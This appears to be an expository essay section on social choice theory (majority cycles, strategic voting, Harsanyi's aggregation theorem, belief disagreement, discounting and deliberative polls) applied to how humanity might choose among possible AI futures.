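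Rankings of futures might produce more majority cycles than rankings of parties do. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of rankings, including results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France. Across the collection, one option beat every other in 86% of cases, but in only 37% of the city rankings. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city was unbeaten but tied with at least one rival, which leaves 35% with no unbeaten city. Cities, like futures, can be better or worse in many unrelated ways. But the comparison is only suggestive, since pollsters haven't collected the rankings of AI futures needed to check for cycles.

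### When everyone shares one line

The cycle between Halt, Tools and Handover would disappear if the Distrustful became convinced that control of the AI in Tools would be widely shared, and so moved Tools above Halt. They would then rank Handover first, Tools second and Halt last.

Tools then beats Halt with the votes of the Builders and the Distrustful, and beats Handover with the votes of the Cautious and the Builders. Handover beats Halt, so the collective ranking is Tools, Handover, Halt. A chair can no longer change the winner by changing the order in which votes are held.

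The new rankings are *single-peaked*. If the futures are placed on a line from least AI to most, with Tools in the middle, each person has a favourite and likes futures less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line, majority voting always produces a consistent ranking. The winner is the favourite of the *median voter*, the person whose favourite is in the middle when everyone's favourites are put in order along the line. With an even number of voters, ties can cause inconsistencies, but adding one imaginary voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking prevents this.

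Voters don't have to agree about which future is best, as long as they judge the futures along the same line. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that rankings with the original example's pattern fit no such line. With three options, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But in the original example, each future is some group's last choice, so none can go in the middle.

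Majority voting can avoid a cycle even if some people's rankings don't fit the line. If just over half of the Distrustful, or about one person in six overall, change their ranking, Tools beats both rivals. This supports Feld and Grofman's more general finding, in *Partial single peakedness*, that a large electorate is very unlikely to cycle if preferences depart even slightly from a pattern in which every ranking is equally common.

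Some political theorists hope that discussion can lead people to arrange the options along the same line. But the Distrustful changed their ranking because they came to expect a different version of Tools. If its developers couldn't guarantee shared control, their old ranking would make sense again, and the cycle could return.

### Reasons to vote dishonestly

The discussion so far has assumed that people report their rankings honestly. In the 1970s, Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that accept any rankings, always pick a single winner and allow any of at least three options to win. Every such rule either has a dictator or is open to *strategic voting*, meaning that in some situation a person can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

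Suppose nine people each vote for one future, and Tools wins any tie. Four vote for Tools, four for Halt and one for Handover, so Tools wins. The Handover supporter is one of the Distrustful and would rather have Halt than Tools. If she votes for Halt instead, Halt wins five to four. Her false vote gets her a better result, but it removes any record that someone wanted Handover.

Tallinn wanted a mechanism that was hard to game, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. It shows that opportunities for strategic voting exist, but not how common they are or how easily people could spot them. One person among billions would rarely change the result, so the greater danger is organised campaigns that tell millions of supporters how to answer.

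Strategic answers can also produce a cycle that honest ones wouldn't. Bochsler suspects this happened in Bern, in which case the voters' real preferences may have been consistent.

Single-peaked preferences help here too. Suppose people report only their favourite point on a shared line, and the rule picks the median. Someone who wants less AI than the median can't gain by claiming to want even less, because that wouldn't move the median. Claiming to want more than the median could only move the result further from what she wants.

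### From Arrow's theorem to "humanity has no goal"

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* cites Arrow's theorem to support its claim that humanity has no coherent objective. It concludes that no logically coherent definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. Political scientists have made similar arguments about democracy. William Riker, quoted in Ingham's *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013), wrote that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

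This conclusion is too strong, because Arrow proved only that every rule breaks at least one of his conditions for some possible pattern of rankings. A rule may still work for the rankings people actually have. After the Distrustful change their minds, for instance, majority voting gives a consistent ranking without a dictator. Showing that humanity has no collective ranking would require evidence about people's actual preferences, and the election studies suggest that cycles are far from inevitable.

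It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that rankings alone may not settle which collective goal to adopt. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the general lesson of Arrow's theorem is to relax independence. Many rules then become available, and they can produce different results from the same rankings. The paper gives an example with 23 voters and three unnamed options, which could be the three futures.

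| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Halt, Tools, Handover |
| 4 | Halt, Handover, Tools |
| 9 | Tools, Handover, Halt |
| 4 | Handover, Halt, Tools |
| 2 | Handover, Tools, Halt |

Majorities cycle, since Halt beats Tools 12–11, Tools beats Handover 13–10 and Handover beats Halt 15–8. Three well-known rules break the cycle in different ways:

- *Instant runoff* removes the future with the fewest first places, which is Handover, and Halt then beats Tools.
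- *Ranked pairs* ignores the narrowest majority, which is Halt's win over Tools, and Tools comes first.
- A points system that gives two points for a first place and one for a second puts Handover first with 25 points, ahead of Tools with 24 and Halt with 20.

Each rule returns a full ranking that an AI could pursue consistently. The difficulty is justifying the choice of one rule to the people who would have won under another.

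### Adding information about strength

One way to choose is to collect more information than rankings. People could grade each future from "terrible" to "excellent", and the collective ranking could follow the median grades. This meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem doesn't cover voting of this kind. But the grades must mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If one person's "good" could be another's "poor", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a similar impossibility returns. People must also grade each future without regard to the others on the list. If they lower their grade for Halt because Handover was added, independence fails in practice.

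Numerical scores show more directly how strength of preference can break a cycle. In this table, the three groups keep their original rankings.

| Group | Halt | Tools | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Builders | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Distrustful | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | **160** | **190** | **110** |

Tools comes first, mainly because the Cautious like it almost as much as they like Halt. The totals can't form a cycle because they are three numbers ordered by size.

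However, adding the scores assumes that a point represents the same strength of preference in every group. If the Distrustful's preferences are twice as strong as their scores indicate, their scores should count double. The totals then become 220 for Halt, 190 for Tools and 210 for Handover, and Tools drops from first place to last. Arrow left strength of preference out of his theorem because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later proved that measuring each person's strength of preference doesn't avoid the impossibility unless the measurements can be compared between people. Harsanyi's theorem supports using a weighted sum of people's utilities, given certain assumptions about risk, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

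## Combining strengths of preference when people disagree about odds and timing

For the theorem he published in 1955, the economist John Harsanyi measured how strongly people prefer one future to another by the gambles they would accept. Suppose a woman among the Cautious gives Halt 100 points and Handover 0. To score Tools, she compares it with a gamble between Halt and Handover. If Tools seems exactly as good to her as a 90% chance of Halt and a 10% chance of Handover, she gives Tools 90 points.

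We can use such scores to predict her other choices. As in Savage's theory, she will pick the gamble with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that each person prefers whichever gamble has the highest expected utility, and that the group does the same. He also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. His last assumption was a version of the Pareto principle: if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, writes the conclusion as a formula, which for n people is:

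u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here u is the group's utility, u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities, and a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights. The constant b does not affect the ranking. Every weight is positive under a stronger Pareto principle, which also requires the group to prefer one option to another when some members do and no member prefers the reverse.

A case with two people shows why the formula has to be a sum. Suppose one policy gives a nurse a utility of 1 and a translator 0, and a second policy does the reverse. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. A third policy gives each person 0.5 for certain. Both are indifferent between the coin toss and the third policy, so the group must be too.

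But the group also judges gambles by expected utility, so it must value the coin toss halfway between the first two policies. The third policy must have that same value. This reasoning applies to any odds and any number of people. The only formula that always gives the right in-between value is a weighted sum plus a constant.

This rules out a group that cares about equality for its own sake. Such a group would prefer the third policy, because the coin toss always leaves somebody with nothing. Critics of Harsanyi, beginning with the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, have objected to what utilitarianism implies about distribution. Anyone who shares their concern must reject one of the assumptions, most plausibly the assumption that a group should judge gambles by expected utility.

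### How much each person counts

People's choices can't determine the weights that the theorem leaves unspecified. If the Cautious woman multiplied all her scores by ten, she would still accept the same gambles, so her choices can't show whether 90 points from her represent a stronger preference than 90 points from her neighbour.

Mongin points out that utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have given everyone the same weight, which Harsanyi's original theorem can't justify. Amartya Sen had objected that the theorem takes one set of utilities as given, so the weights could change whenever people's utilities did. Mongin answered with a version that covers every possible set of utilities and adds a condition like Arrow's independence, so the weights stay fixed whatever people want. The weights still don't have to be equal, and equal weights mean little unless one person's utility can be compared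 with another's.

One way to make people's scores comparable is to rescale them so that each person's best future gets 1 and their worst gets 0. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) mentions a recent theorem that leads to this rule. The rule treats people alike, but its result depends on which futures are being compared.

Suppose the list contains only Halt and Tools. A woman who prefers Tools gives it 1 and Halt 0, her neighbour does the reverse, and the two futures tie. Someone then adds human extinction to the list. The woman thinks Halt is a mild disappointment compared with extinction, so her scores become 1 for Tools, 0.9 for Halt and 0 for extinction. Her neighbour thinks Tools is nearly as bad as extinction, so he gives Halt 1, Tools 0.1 and extinction 0. Halt now wins by 1.9 to 1.1. Adding extinction broke the tie, even though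 both people rank it last and neither has changed their mind about Halt or Tools.

Sen raised another problem, which Baccelli and Pivato (2020) describe in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*. Utilities based on gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how well off they would be. Two nurses might both expect their lives in Tools to be halfway between their best and worst futures. One doesn't mind risk and gives Tools 50 points. The other hates risk and would give up Tools only for an 80% chance of her best future, so she gives it 80. Adding their scores counts her dislike of risk as a stronger preference for Tools.

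Better measurement won't remove these difficulties, because setting the weights is partly a moral decision.

### An AI race that both sides want

Even when people agree on the weights, Harsanyi's theorem requires them all to use the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, call this "rather restrictive", since people who want the same things often disagree about how to get them. To show what can go wrong, they give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. The same numbers also fit two blocs deciding whether to race to build powerful AI.

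| | No race | Bloc A wins | Bloc B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A's utility | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Bloc B's utility | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **0** | **−4** | **−4** |

Each bloc gives itself an 85% chance of winning. Its expected utility from racing is therefore:

(0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × −5) = 0.10

Both blocs want to race, so under the Pareto principle the group should prefer a race. Yet their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 170%, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Racing is worthwhile for a bloc only if its chance of winning is above about 83%. Both chances can't be that high, so if the blocs agreed on the odds, at least one would refuse to race.

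This isn't a failure of coordination that a treaty could fix, because neither bloc would want to sign one.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. If the group adopts bloc A's odds, A's expected gain is 0.10 and B's expected loss is 4.10, so the group will prefer the race only if it gives A more than 41 times as much weight as B. If the harm from losing rises from 5 to 5.6, both blocs still want to race, because each expects to gain 0.01, but A would need more than 461 times B's weight. As the harm approaches about 5.67, the required ratio grows without limit. A rule that respects unanimity in every such case therefore has to give B's interests no weight.

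Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved general versions of this result. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) summarises them as showing that if people disagree about probabilities and the group maximises expected utility, the Pareto principle leads to dictatorship. In Mongin's theorem, the dictator may control only the group's probabilities or only its utilities. Under a stronger form of the principle, no rule is possible. The 2025 paper adds that giving the group more freedom in how it handles people's beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because a group that respects every unanimous preference still tends to ignore somebody.

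### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin thought the fault lay in the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997, Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions next to a rich and rapidly modernising one. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between them. Everyone wants the bridge, but for different reasons. Some people in the poor country expect it to sweep away their traditional way of life, and look forward to that. The rest expect it to change very little, and would be horrified if it did more.

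Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, because people agree on the choice only through opposed beliefs and opposed values that happen to cancel out. He argues that the organisation needs reasons to build the bridge and can get them only from people's own reasons. Those reasons contradict each other, so the agreement justifies neither building the bridge nor refusing to build it. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that society should forbid the duel, only that society can't justify it by pointing out that both men agreed.

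Such cases aren't rare. Mongin shows that, in Savage's theory, two people will agree spuriously about infinitely many choices if they assign different probabilities to events and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

Spurious unanimity could also affect the choice of an aggregation rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds majority rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Supporters of Halt and Tools might likewise agree to a world referendum because each group expects to win, and their agreement might end once the votes are counted.

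To ignore spurious agreement, a mechanism would first have to detect it by separating what people believe from what they value. That can be impossible if the value of a prize depends on which future arrives, as it did for the woman whose bets on Tools misrepresented her beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante say this is part of the reason the economists Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject combining beliefs and values separately. Sprumont keeps the full Pareto principle and accepts that the group will no longer maximise expected utility.

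### Limiting the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. The group must be indifferent between two such options whenever all its members are. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. With equal weights, the group puts bloc A's chance of winning at 50%, the average of 85% and 15%. Each bloc's expected utility from racing is then −2, so the group rejects the race.

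The authors also found this encouraging for political reasons. They feared that if nobody could combine everyone's preferences, a government might feel free to represent only its own supporters.

But averaging people's beliefs can give the wrong answer, even when the beliefs are reasonable and everyone agrees. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and both happen to draw white. Each is 90% sure that the other drew black, and therefore that exactly one of them drew white. The average of their beliefs is also 90%. But an observer who hears both estimates can work out that both people drew white, so it is certainly false that exactly one of them did.

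The two people in this example agree exactly on the probability, so the restricted Pareto principle still applies. If both wanted to bet on exactly one white ball, the principle would require the group to approve a bet it was certain to lose. Experts on AI could be in the same position if each had seen a different warning sign and thought it was the only one.

Simple averaging also causes a problem when new evidence arrives, because the result depends on whether the group averages the experts' beliefs before or after they are updated. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90% chance that people can control strong AI and another thinks there is a 10% chance. A test then gives a result that is four times as likely if control is possible. If the group averages first and then updates on the test, it arrives at 80%. If the experts update first, they arrive at about 97% and 31%, which average 64%.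 Pivato and Tchouante report that the economist Franz Dietrich avoids this problem by using a geometric average, which gives 80% either way in this example.

Their own solution doesn't specify what the group believes. They apply a weak Pareto principle to bets whose odds people almost agree on, even when their other beliefs are very different. For example, people may disagree by decades about when AI will first run most of an economy. But if someone records the moment in seconds to many decimal places, almost everyone will give a 50% chance that the last digit is even. A policy that brings about Halt if the digit is even and Handover if it is odd is effectively a coin toss. People agree more closely on the odds when the digit is further from the decimal point.

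For such bets, Pivato and Tchouante require only that when everyone clearly prefers one option to another, the group doesn't clearly prefer the other. If everyone also agrees on the ranking of at least one pair of lotteries, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, though some weights may be zero. They see the lack of any rule for beliefs as an advantage, because finding out what is likely requires evidence, while deciding whose interests count is an ethical question.

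That separation is sensible but incomplete. If the blocs count equally, the race comes out at −4 on any odds, but for most AI policies the result depends on the odds. When people disagree only about what to expect, as the pensioner and her son did, adding their utilities won't settle the choice until someone decides which odds to use.

### When people withhold judgement

People often don't have exact odds. If bloc A puts its chance of winning anywhere from 40% to 90%, it can't say that racing is better, because racing would be a bad bet at 40%. Acknowledging uncertainty can therefore prevent some spurious agreement. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes an earlier theorem that when people have ranges like this, everyone can be given weight under the ordinary Pareto principle if at least one probability lies within everyone's range.

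Kurata and Nakamura ask whether a group should also respect doubts that everyone shares. Their principle is that if nobody judges one option to be at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. The status quo gives both 0. Ann and Bob both think the chance of the first state is between 20% and 80%.

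If the first state has an 80% chance, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform and Bob expects to lose 50. If it has a 20% chance, Ann expects to lose 50 and Bob expects to gain 10. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, so under the principle the group can't say it either. But the reform leaves them worse off by a total of 40 in both states, so a group that counted them equally would reject it whatever the odds. Their agreement is spurious even though their beliefs are identical, because Ann's doubt about the status quo depends on a high chance of the first state and Bob's depends on a low one.

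Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if people's tastes differ enough, a group that follows the principle can take account of several people's tastes only if those people share a single exact probability. Otherwise, it must follow one person's tastes alone.

They repair the principle by applying it only when people agree about which relevant outcomes are better. The group can then give weight to everyone, but it has to keep much of their uncertainty. For example, if everyone thinks the chance of controlling strong AI is between 20% and 80%, the group has to treat both ends of that range as possible. It then can't rank Halt against further development if the ranking depends on where in that range the true chance lies.

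This accurately describes what such a group knows, but the ranking is incomplete, so it is not a full collective goal. Kurata and Nakamura suggest that a group could complete its ranking with an extra rule, such as judging each option by its worst expected result. The completed ranking would no longer fully satisfy their principle.

### Giving more weight to whoever predicts better

The AI researcher Andrew Critch kept the Pareto principle and gave up fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people with different beliefs who might build a machine to act for both of them. They want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Each judges the policies by her own beliefs. Such a policy maximises:

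w₁ × (first person's expected utility, on her beliefs) + w₂ × (second person's expected utility, on her beliefs)

Now suppose the machine will see the result of a safety test before it acts. Each person's expected utility includes what happens after a failed test, multiplied by how likely she thinks failure is. Someone who thinks failure very unlikely cares little about what the machine does in that case. The best policy therefore favours the other person if the test fails. In general:

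new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to what the machine observed

For example, a Halt supporter thinks there is a 90% chance that the test will fail, and a Tools supporter thinks there is a 10% chance. They start with equal weights. If the test fails, the Halt supporter has 90% of the weight. If they gave the same odds for a second test and it also fails, she has almost 99%. The change in weight settles a bet that both people wanted to make, since each expected to win it. It does not reflect a new judgment about whose interests matter.

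*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) restates the result and tries it out with a simple agent in a simple environment. It contrasts the result with Harsanyi's theorem, in which the weights stay fixed because people share the same beliefs.

The arrangement might persuade rivals to build one system together when they would otherwise build two. But if the Tools supporter lost the bet after two failed tests, the machine would give almost no weight to what she wants, even on questions that have nothing to do with safety. Being wrong about a test is a poor reason to care less about her life, though it is a good reason to trust her predictions less. Her children might also inherit her tiny share, though they predicted nothing.

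Critch's machine also acts on spurious unanimity. If the two blocs had to choose between racing and not racing, it would race, because each bloc expects to gain by its own estimate of the odds. Anyone who accepts Mongin's argument will see this as a serious defect. Critch's result still shows what a joint AI would have to do if both parties insisted on getting the best deal as each judged it.

### When people differ in patience

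Disagreement about timing causes similar trouble. A *discount factor* is the number by which a person multiplies the value of a benefit for each year she has to wait. Jackson and Yariv note that discount factors weight years in the way that probabilities weight states of the world.

Suppose one person has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and another has 0.9. They count equally and share all benefits. They can have a benefit worth 10 at one date or wait another year for one worth 13.

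| | 10 now, or 13 in a year | 10 in ten years, or 13 in eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient person (0.5) | 10 or 6.5 | 0.010 or 0.006 |
| Patient person (0.9) | 10 or 11.7 | 3.49 or 4.08 |
| **Average** | **10 or 9.1** | **1.75 or 2.04** |

The impatient person always prefers the 10, and the patient person always prefers the 13. As a pair, though, they choose the 10 if it is available now and the 13 if both dates are ten years away. The impatient person cares so little about anything a decade away that the patient person's preference determines the pair's choice.

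A society could make decisions about AI in the same way. Suppose launching Handover on a certain date is worth 10, and launching it a year later, after more safety work, is worth 13. Ten years before the first date, the society decides to wait the extra year. When the first date arrives, it launches Handover, although nobody has learned anything new or changed their preferences.

The discount factors in this example are not extreme. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes a survey of about 7,000 students in 53 countries. The median country's discount rate was 100% a year (a factor of 0.5), and Australia's was 14% (a factor of about 0.88). These figures come from students, so they may not reflect how the public values the distant future. In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, differences within countries made up 86.5% of the variation in patience,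 so setting a separate goal for each country would leave most of the disagreement in place.

Jackson and Yariv prove that adding up utilities always makes a group *present-biased* if its members value benefits alike but differ in patience. This means the group is more impatient about choices that are close than about the same choices further away. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group multiplies a benefit t years away by 1/(1 + t). A benefit next year gets half the weight of the same benefit today, and one nine years away gets a tenth. An AI that modelled humanity as one person would conclude that this person kept abandoning earlier plans, even if every actual human was consistent over time.

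### Why a compromise discount factor fails

The pair could try to avoid reversals by agreeing on a discount factor of 0.7, halfway between their own. But suppose they must choose between two plans for sharing the income from AI.

| Plan | This year | Next year | Year after | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 200 | 200 | 200 | 350 | 542 | 438 |
| Uneven | 246 | 60 | 300 | 351 | 543 | 435 |

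Both people prefer the uneven plan, the impatient one for the extra money this year and the patient one for the larger total. With the compromise factor, the pair would choose the steady plan instead.

Jackson and Yariv prove that if people have different discount factors, a smooth collective utility function that is time-consistent and respects unanimous preferences must use one member's discount factor. If no two people share a discount factor, that member is a dictator. The problem disappears if everyone is equally patient, even if they value other things differently.

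They also tested how people make such decisions for others. In a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, 60 participants each made 38 choices that determined payments to groups of three. The researchers assigned discount factors to the group members and converted later payments into present values, so nobody had to wait.

In one choice, the earlier option was worth 105 to each of two members, and the later option was worth 32 to one and 144 to the other. The third member got 80 either way, so the earlier option had the higher total. Delaying both options by one period changed the two members' values to 21 and 95 for the earlier option and 6 and 130 for the later one, which gave the later option the higher total. More than a third of participants switched from the earlier option to the later one.

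Over all the relevant choices, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one person was consistent. Just under a third behaved like pure utilitarians, who simply add up payments, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

### Keeping the weights from a starting date

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv define consistency too strictly. Ordinarily, a group is consistent if it still wants to follow its plan when the time comes. Jackson and Yariv also require the group to judge the future the same way at every date, which means giving people the same weights each year. Millner and Heal prove that a group whose members differ in patience can stick to its plans if it drops this requirement.

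The group chooses weights at a starting date and then adjusts them by a fixed formula:

weight after t years ∝ starting weight × (person's discount factor)ᵗ

The pair start with equal weights. The impatient person's share falls to 36% after one year and 0.3% after ten. When the pair reach the choice between 10 at once and 13 a year later, waiting is worth about 11.7 under the adjusted weights, so they wait, as planned.

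The impatient person loses almost all his influence later because the plan gave more weight to what he wanted early on. This may look unfair, but the changing weights are equivalent to judging the whole plan from the starting date with equal weights throughout.

Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner divides it equally. Ada spends her share quickly and Bertha saves most of hers. Ten years later, a planner who still gave the twins equal weight and looked only at the future would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would think Ada had already had her share.

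The story is persuasive, and some evidence suggests that families behave this way. Millner and Heal cite a study of household spending that clearly rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for weights that change over time. They also point out that the laboratory experiment never tested whether people keep to a plan, because participants made one-off choices and never had to return to a decision after the first payment. The experiment does show that delaying both options changes people's choices.

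Ada and Bertha are the same two people throughout, but a society's members change over time. If a society used the pair's discount factors, its impatient members would have less than a trillionth of the weight after 50 years. Many of the impatient people alive by then would have been born after the plan began, so they would have had none of the early benefits that were supposed to make up for their low weight.

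Millner and Heal recognise that later generations change the problem. They imagine a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. In each period, the citizens alive at the time decide how much to extract, and some care more than others about their descendants. Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, so it could reverse plans made by people who are no longer in charge.

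They also describe a consistent alternative, which counts every citizen's lifetime utility, whenever they are born. Each person's weight would be a moral choice and wouldn't shrink just because somebody else was impatient. But living citizens would have to set aside their own opinions about how much future people matter, and guess what those people will want.

An AI could make either arrangement much more rigid than a government could. If it kept the founders' weights, it would delay Handover as they had planned, even if most people alive on the launch date wanted to go ahead. If it let each generation reset the weights, people could correct the founders' mistakes, but they could also cancel the extra year of safety work just before it began.

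## What deliberation does to disagreement

All the rules covered so far combine people's preferences and beliefs as they are. *Deliberation*, structured discussion with information and argument before people state their preferences, could change those preferences and beliefs.

Discussion can change what people want. One of the Cautious might hear a disabled man describe what stronger AI would do for him and decide she prefers Tools to Halt. Discussion can also change what people expect. The pensioner and her son place the same value on each future, so they would agree about AI if either persuaded the other about the odds. Discussion can also give people a shared view of what they are arguing about without changing what they want or expect.

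Sharing information can solve problems that averaging can't. In Mongin's urn example, two people would approve a bet they were certain to lose, because neither knew that the other had also drawn a white ball. They could have avoided this by telling each other what they had drawn. But people don't always have a reason to be honest. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List 2017) reviews models of juries that talk before voting. If all the jurors would convict on the same strength of evidence, each does best by truthfully reporting what she knows. If their standards differ, some may do better by misreporting, and requiring a unanimous verdict makes this worse. An engineer who wants Tools whatever the risk could likewise have a reason to keep quiet about a failed safety test.

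### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

If discussion made everyone want the same thing, no aggregation rule would be necessary. Few groups of any size ever get that far. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argue that deliberation can help in a less ambitious way, by creating the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results. The main condition is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that they all fit one shared line of options. List describes how discussion might bring this about:

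1. People settle on one issue that the choice turns on.
2. They agree on where each option falls along that issue.
3. Each person picks a favourite point and likes other options less the further they are from it.

Suppose a group is discussing power stations and learns that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleanest and costs most. Someone worried about bills ranks them coal, gas, wind. Someone worried about the air ranks them wind, gas, coal. Their rankings are opposite, but both see a trade-off between cost and pollution, and neither puts gas last. If everyone in the group sees the same trade-off and nobody puts gas last, majority preferences can't cycle.

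The same process would remove the cycle between Halt, Tools and Handover if the Distrustful came to see the choice as one about how much AI to have. But their concern is who holds power. If they drop it to fit in with everyone else, the group gets a consistent ranking by ignoring the main objection of a third of its members.

Critics also doubt that most issues can be arranged along one line. List replies that weaker agreement is enough to prevent cycles. For example, majorities can't cycle among three futures if nobody ranks Handover first, however much people disagree about everything else. But even a few people ranking Handover first would violate this condition.

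List also describes his own theorem, which resembles Arrow's. Suppose a process of deliberation can start from any set of rankings and always ends with proper rankings. Suppose also that it leaves unanimous groups unanimous, that people don't always ignore their initial views, and that their later views on any two options depend only on what everyone first thought about those two. If there are more than two options, the only process that meets all these conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. The last condition is the one to give up, because talking about Handover can reasonably change how someone compares Halt with Tools. But without that condition, people may be able to steer the discussion by misstating their views on a third option.

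### Power stations, an airport and the Queen

The political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues developed *deliberative polling* to find out what the public would think after considering an issue properly. They give a questionnaire to a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to panels of experts who disagree. Then they answer the same questionnaire again.

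List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used nine of these polls to test whether discussion brings preferences closer to a shared line. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity in Texas, an airport and tax sharing in New Haven, the Australian head of state, and the British monarchy. For each issue, the researchers looked for the line that fitted the most people's rankings and calculated:

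closeness to single-peaked = people whose rankings fit that line ÷ all participants

In the original cycle between the Cautious, the Builders and the Distrustful, this is two-thirds, the lowest possible value for three options if nobody ranks two options equally. When half of the Distrustful move Tools above Halt, it rises to five-sixths. The minimum falls to one-third with four options and two-fifteenths with five.

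| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Share fitting one line before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, tax sharing) | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply) | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High (airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy) | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The biggest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether the towns around New Haven should share their property taxes. The four options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they had an obvious order for people to recognize. Half the groups discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first, and in each half most or all of the rise on taxes came in the period when the groups were discussing taxes. Reading the news or the briefing material is therefore unlikely to have caused it.

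Deliberation didn't generally bring people to agree on what to do. In one of the Texas polls, 112 of the 156 people with a recorded first choice favoured saving energy over building anything before they deliberated. Only 79 of 225 did afterwards, and the rest were spread across coal, gas and renewables. Yet the share of people whose rankings fitted one line rose from 37% to 50%.

The effect disappeared on the three issues that people already knew well. Support among the Australians for a president elected by the public fell from 170 people to 67, and support for one appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209, but the share of people whose preferences fit one line fell from 83% to 78%. That share rose among people who did well on a factual quiz at the end and fell sharply among those who didn't. List and colleagues take this as a sign that learning drives the effect. This is plausible, but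 people who do well on quizzes may differ in other ways.

AI in general now gets at least as much attention as the monarchy did, so discussion might do little to organise people's views on it. Discussion might do more to organise their views on whole futures, because few people have spent much time comparing Tools with Handover.

The study is weaker evidence that deliberation prevents Condorcet cycles than it first appears, because on all 13 issues some option could already beat or tie every other before any discussion, leaving no cycle at the top to remove. Deliberation did change which option won on eight of the 13 issues. If AI futures behave like these issues, whether to poll people before or after discussion will matter more than the danger of a cycle.

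### How long changed minds last

In September 2019, Fishkin's team brought more than 500 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend called *America in One Room*. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans from Democrats.

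The share of Republicans who wanted the US to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% after it. Democrats moved in the same direction, with opposition to cutting numbers rising from 58% to 75%, but they had less room to move, so the parties ended up closer together. Republican support for protecting people brought to the US illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. The control group hardly changed. But discussion brought the parties no closer on a Green New Deal.

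Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that the parties moved closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. When the researchers questioned the participants again ten months later, opinions had largely returned to where they started, and the long-term effects "appear to wash out" compared with the control group.

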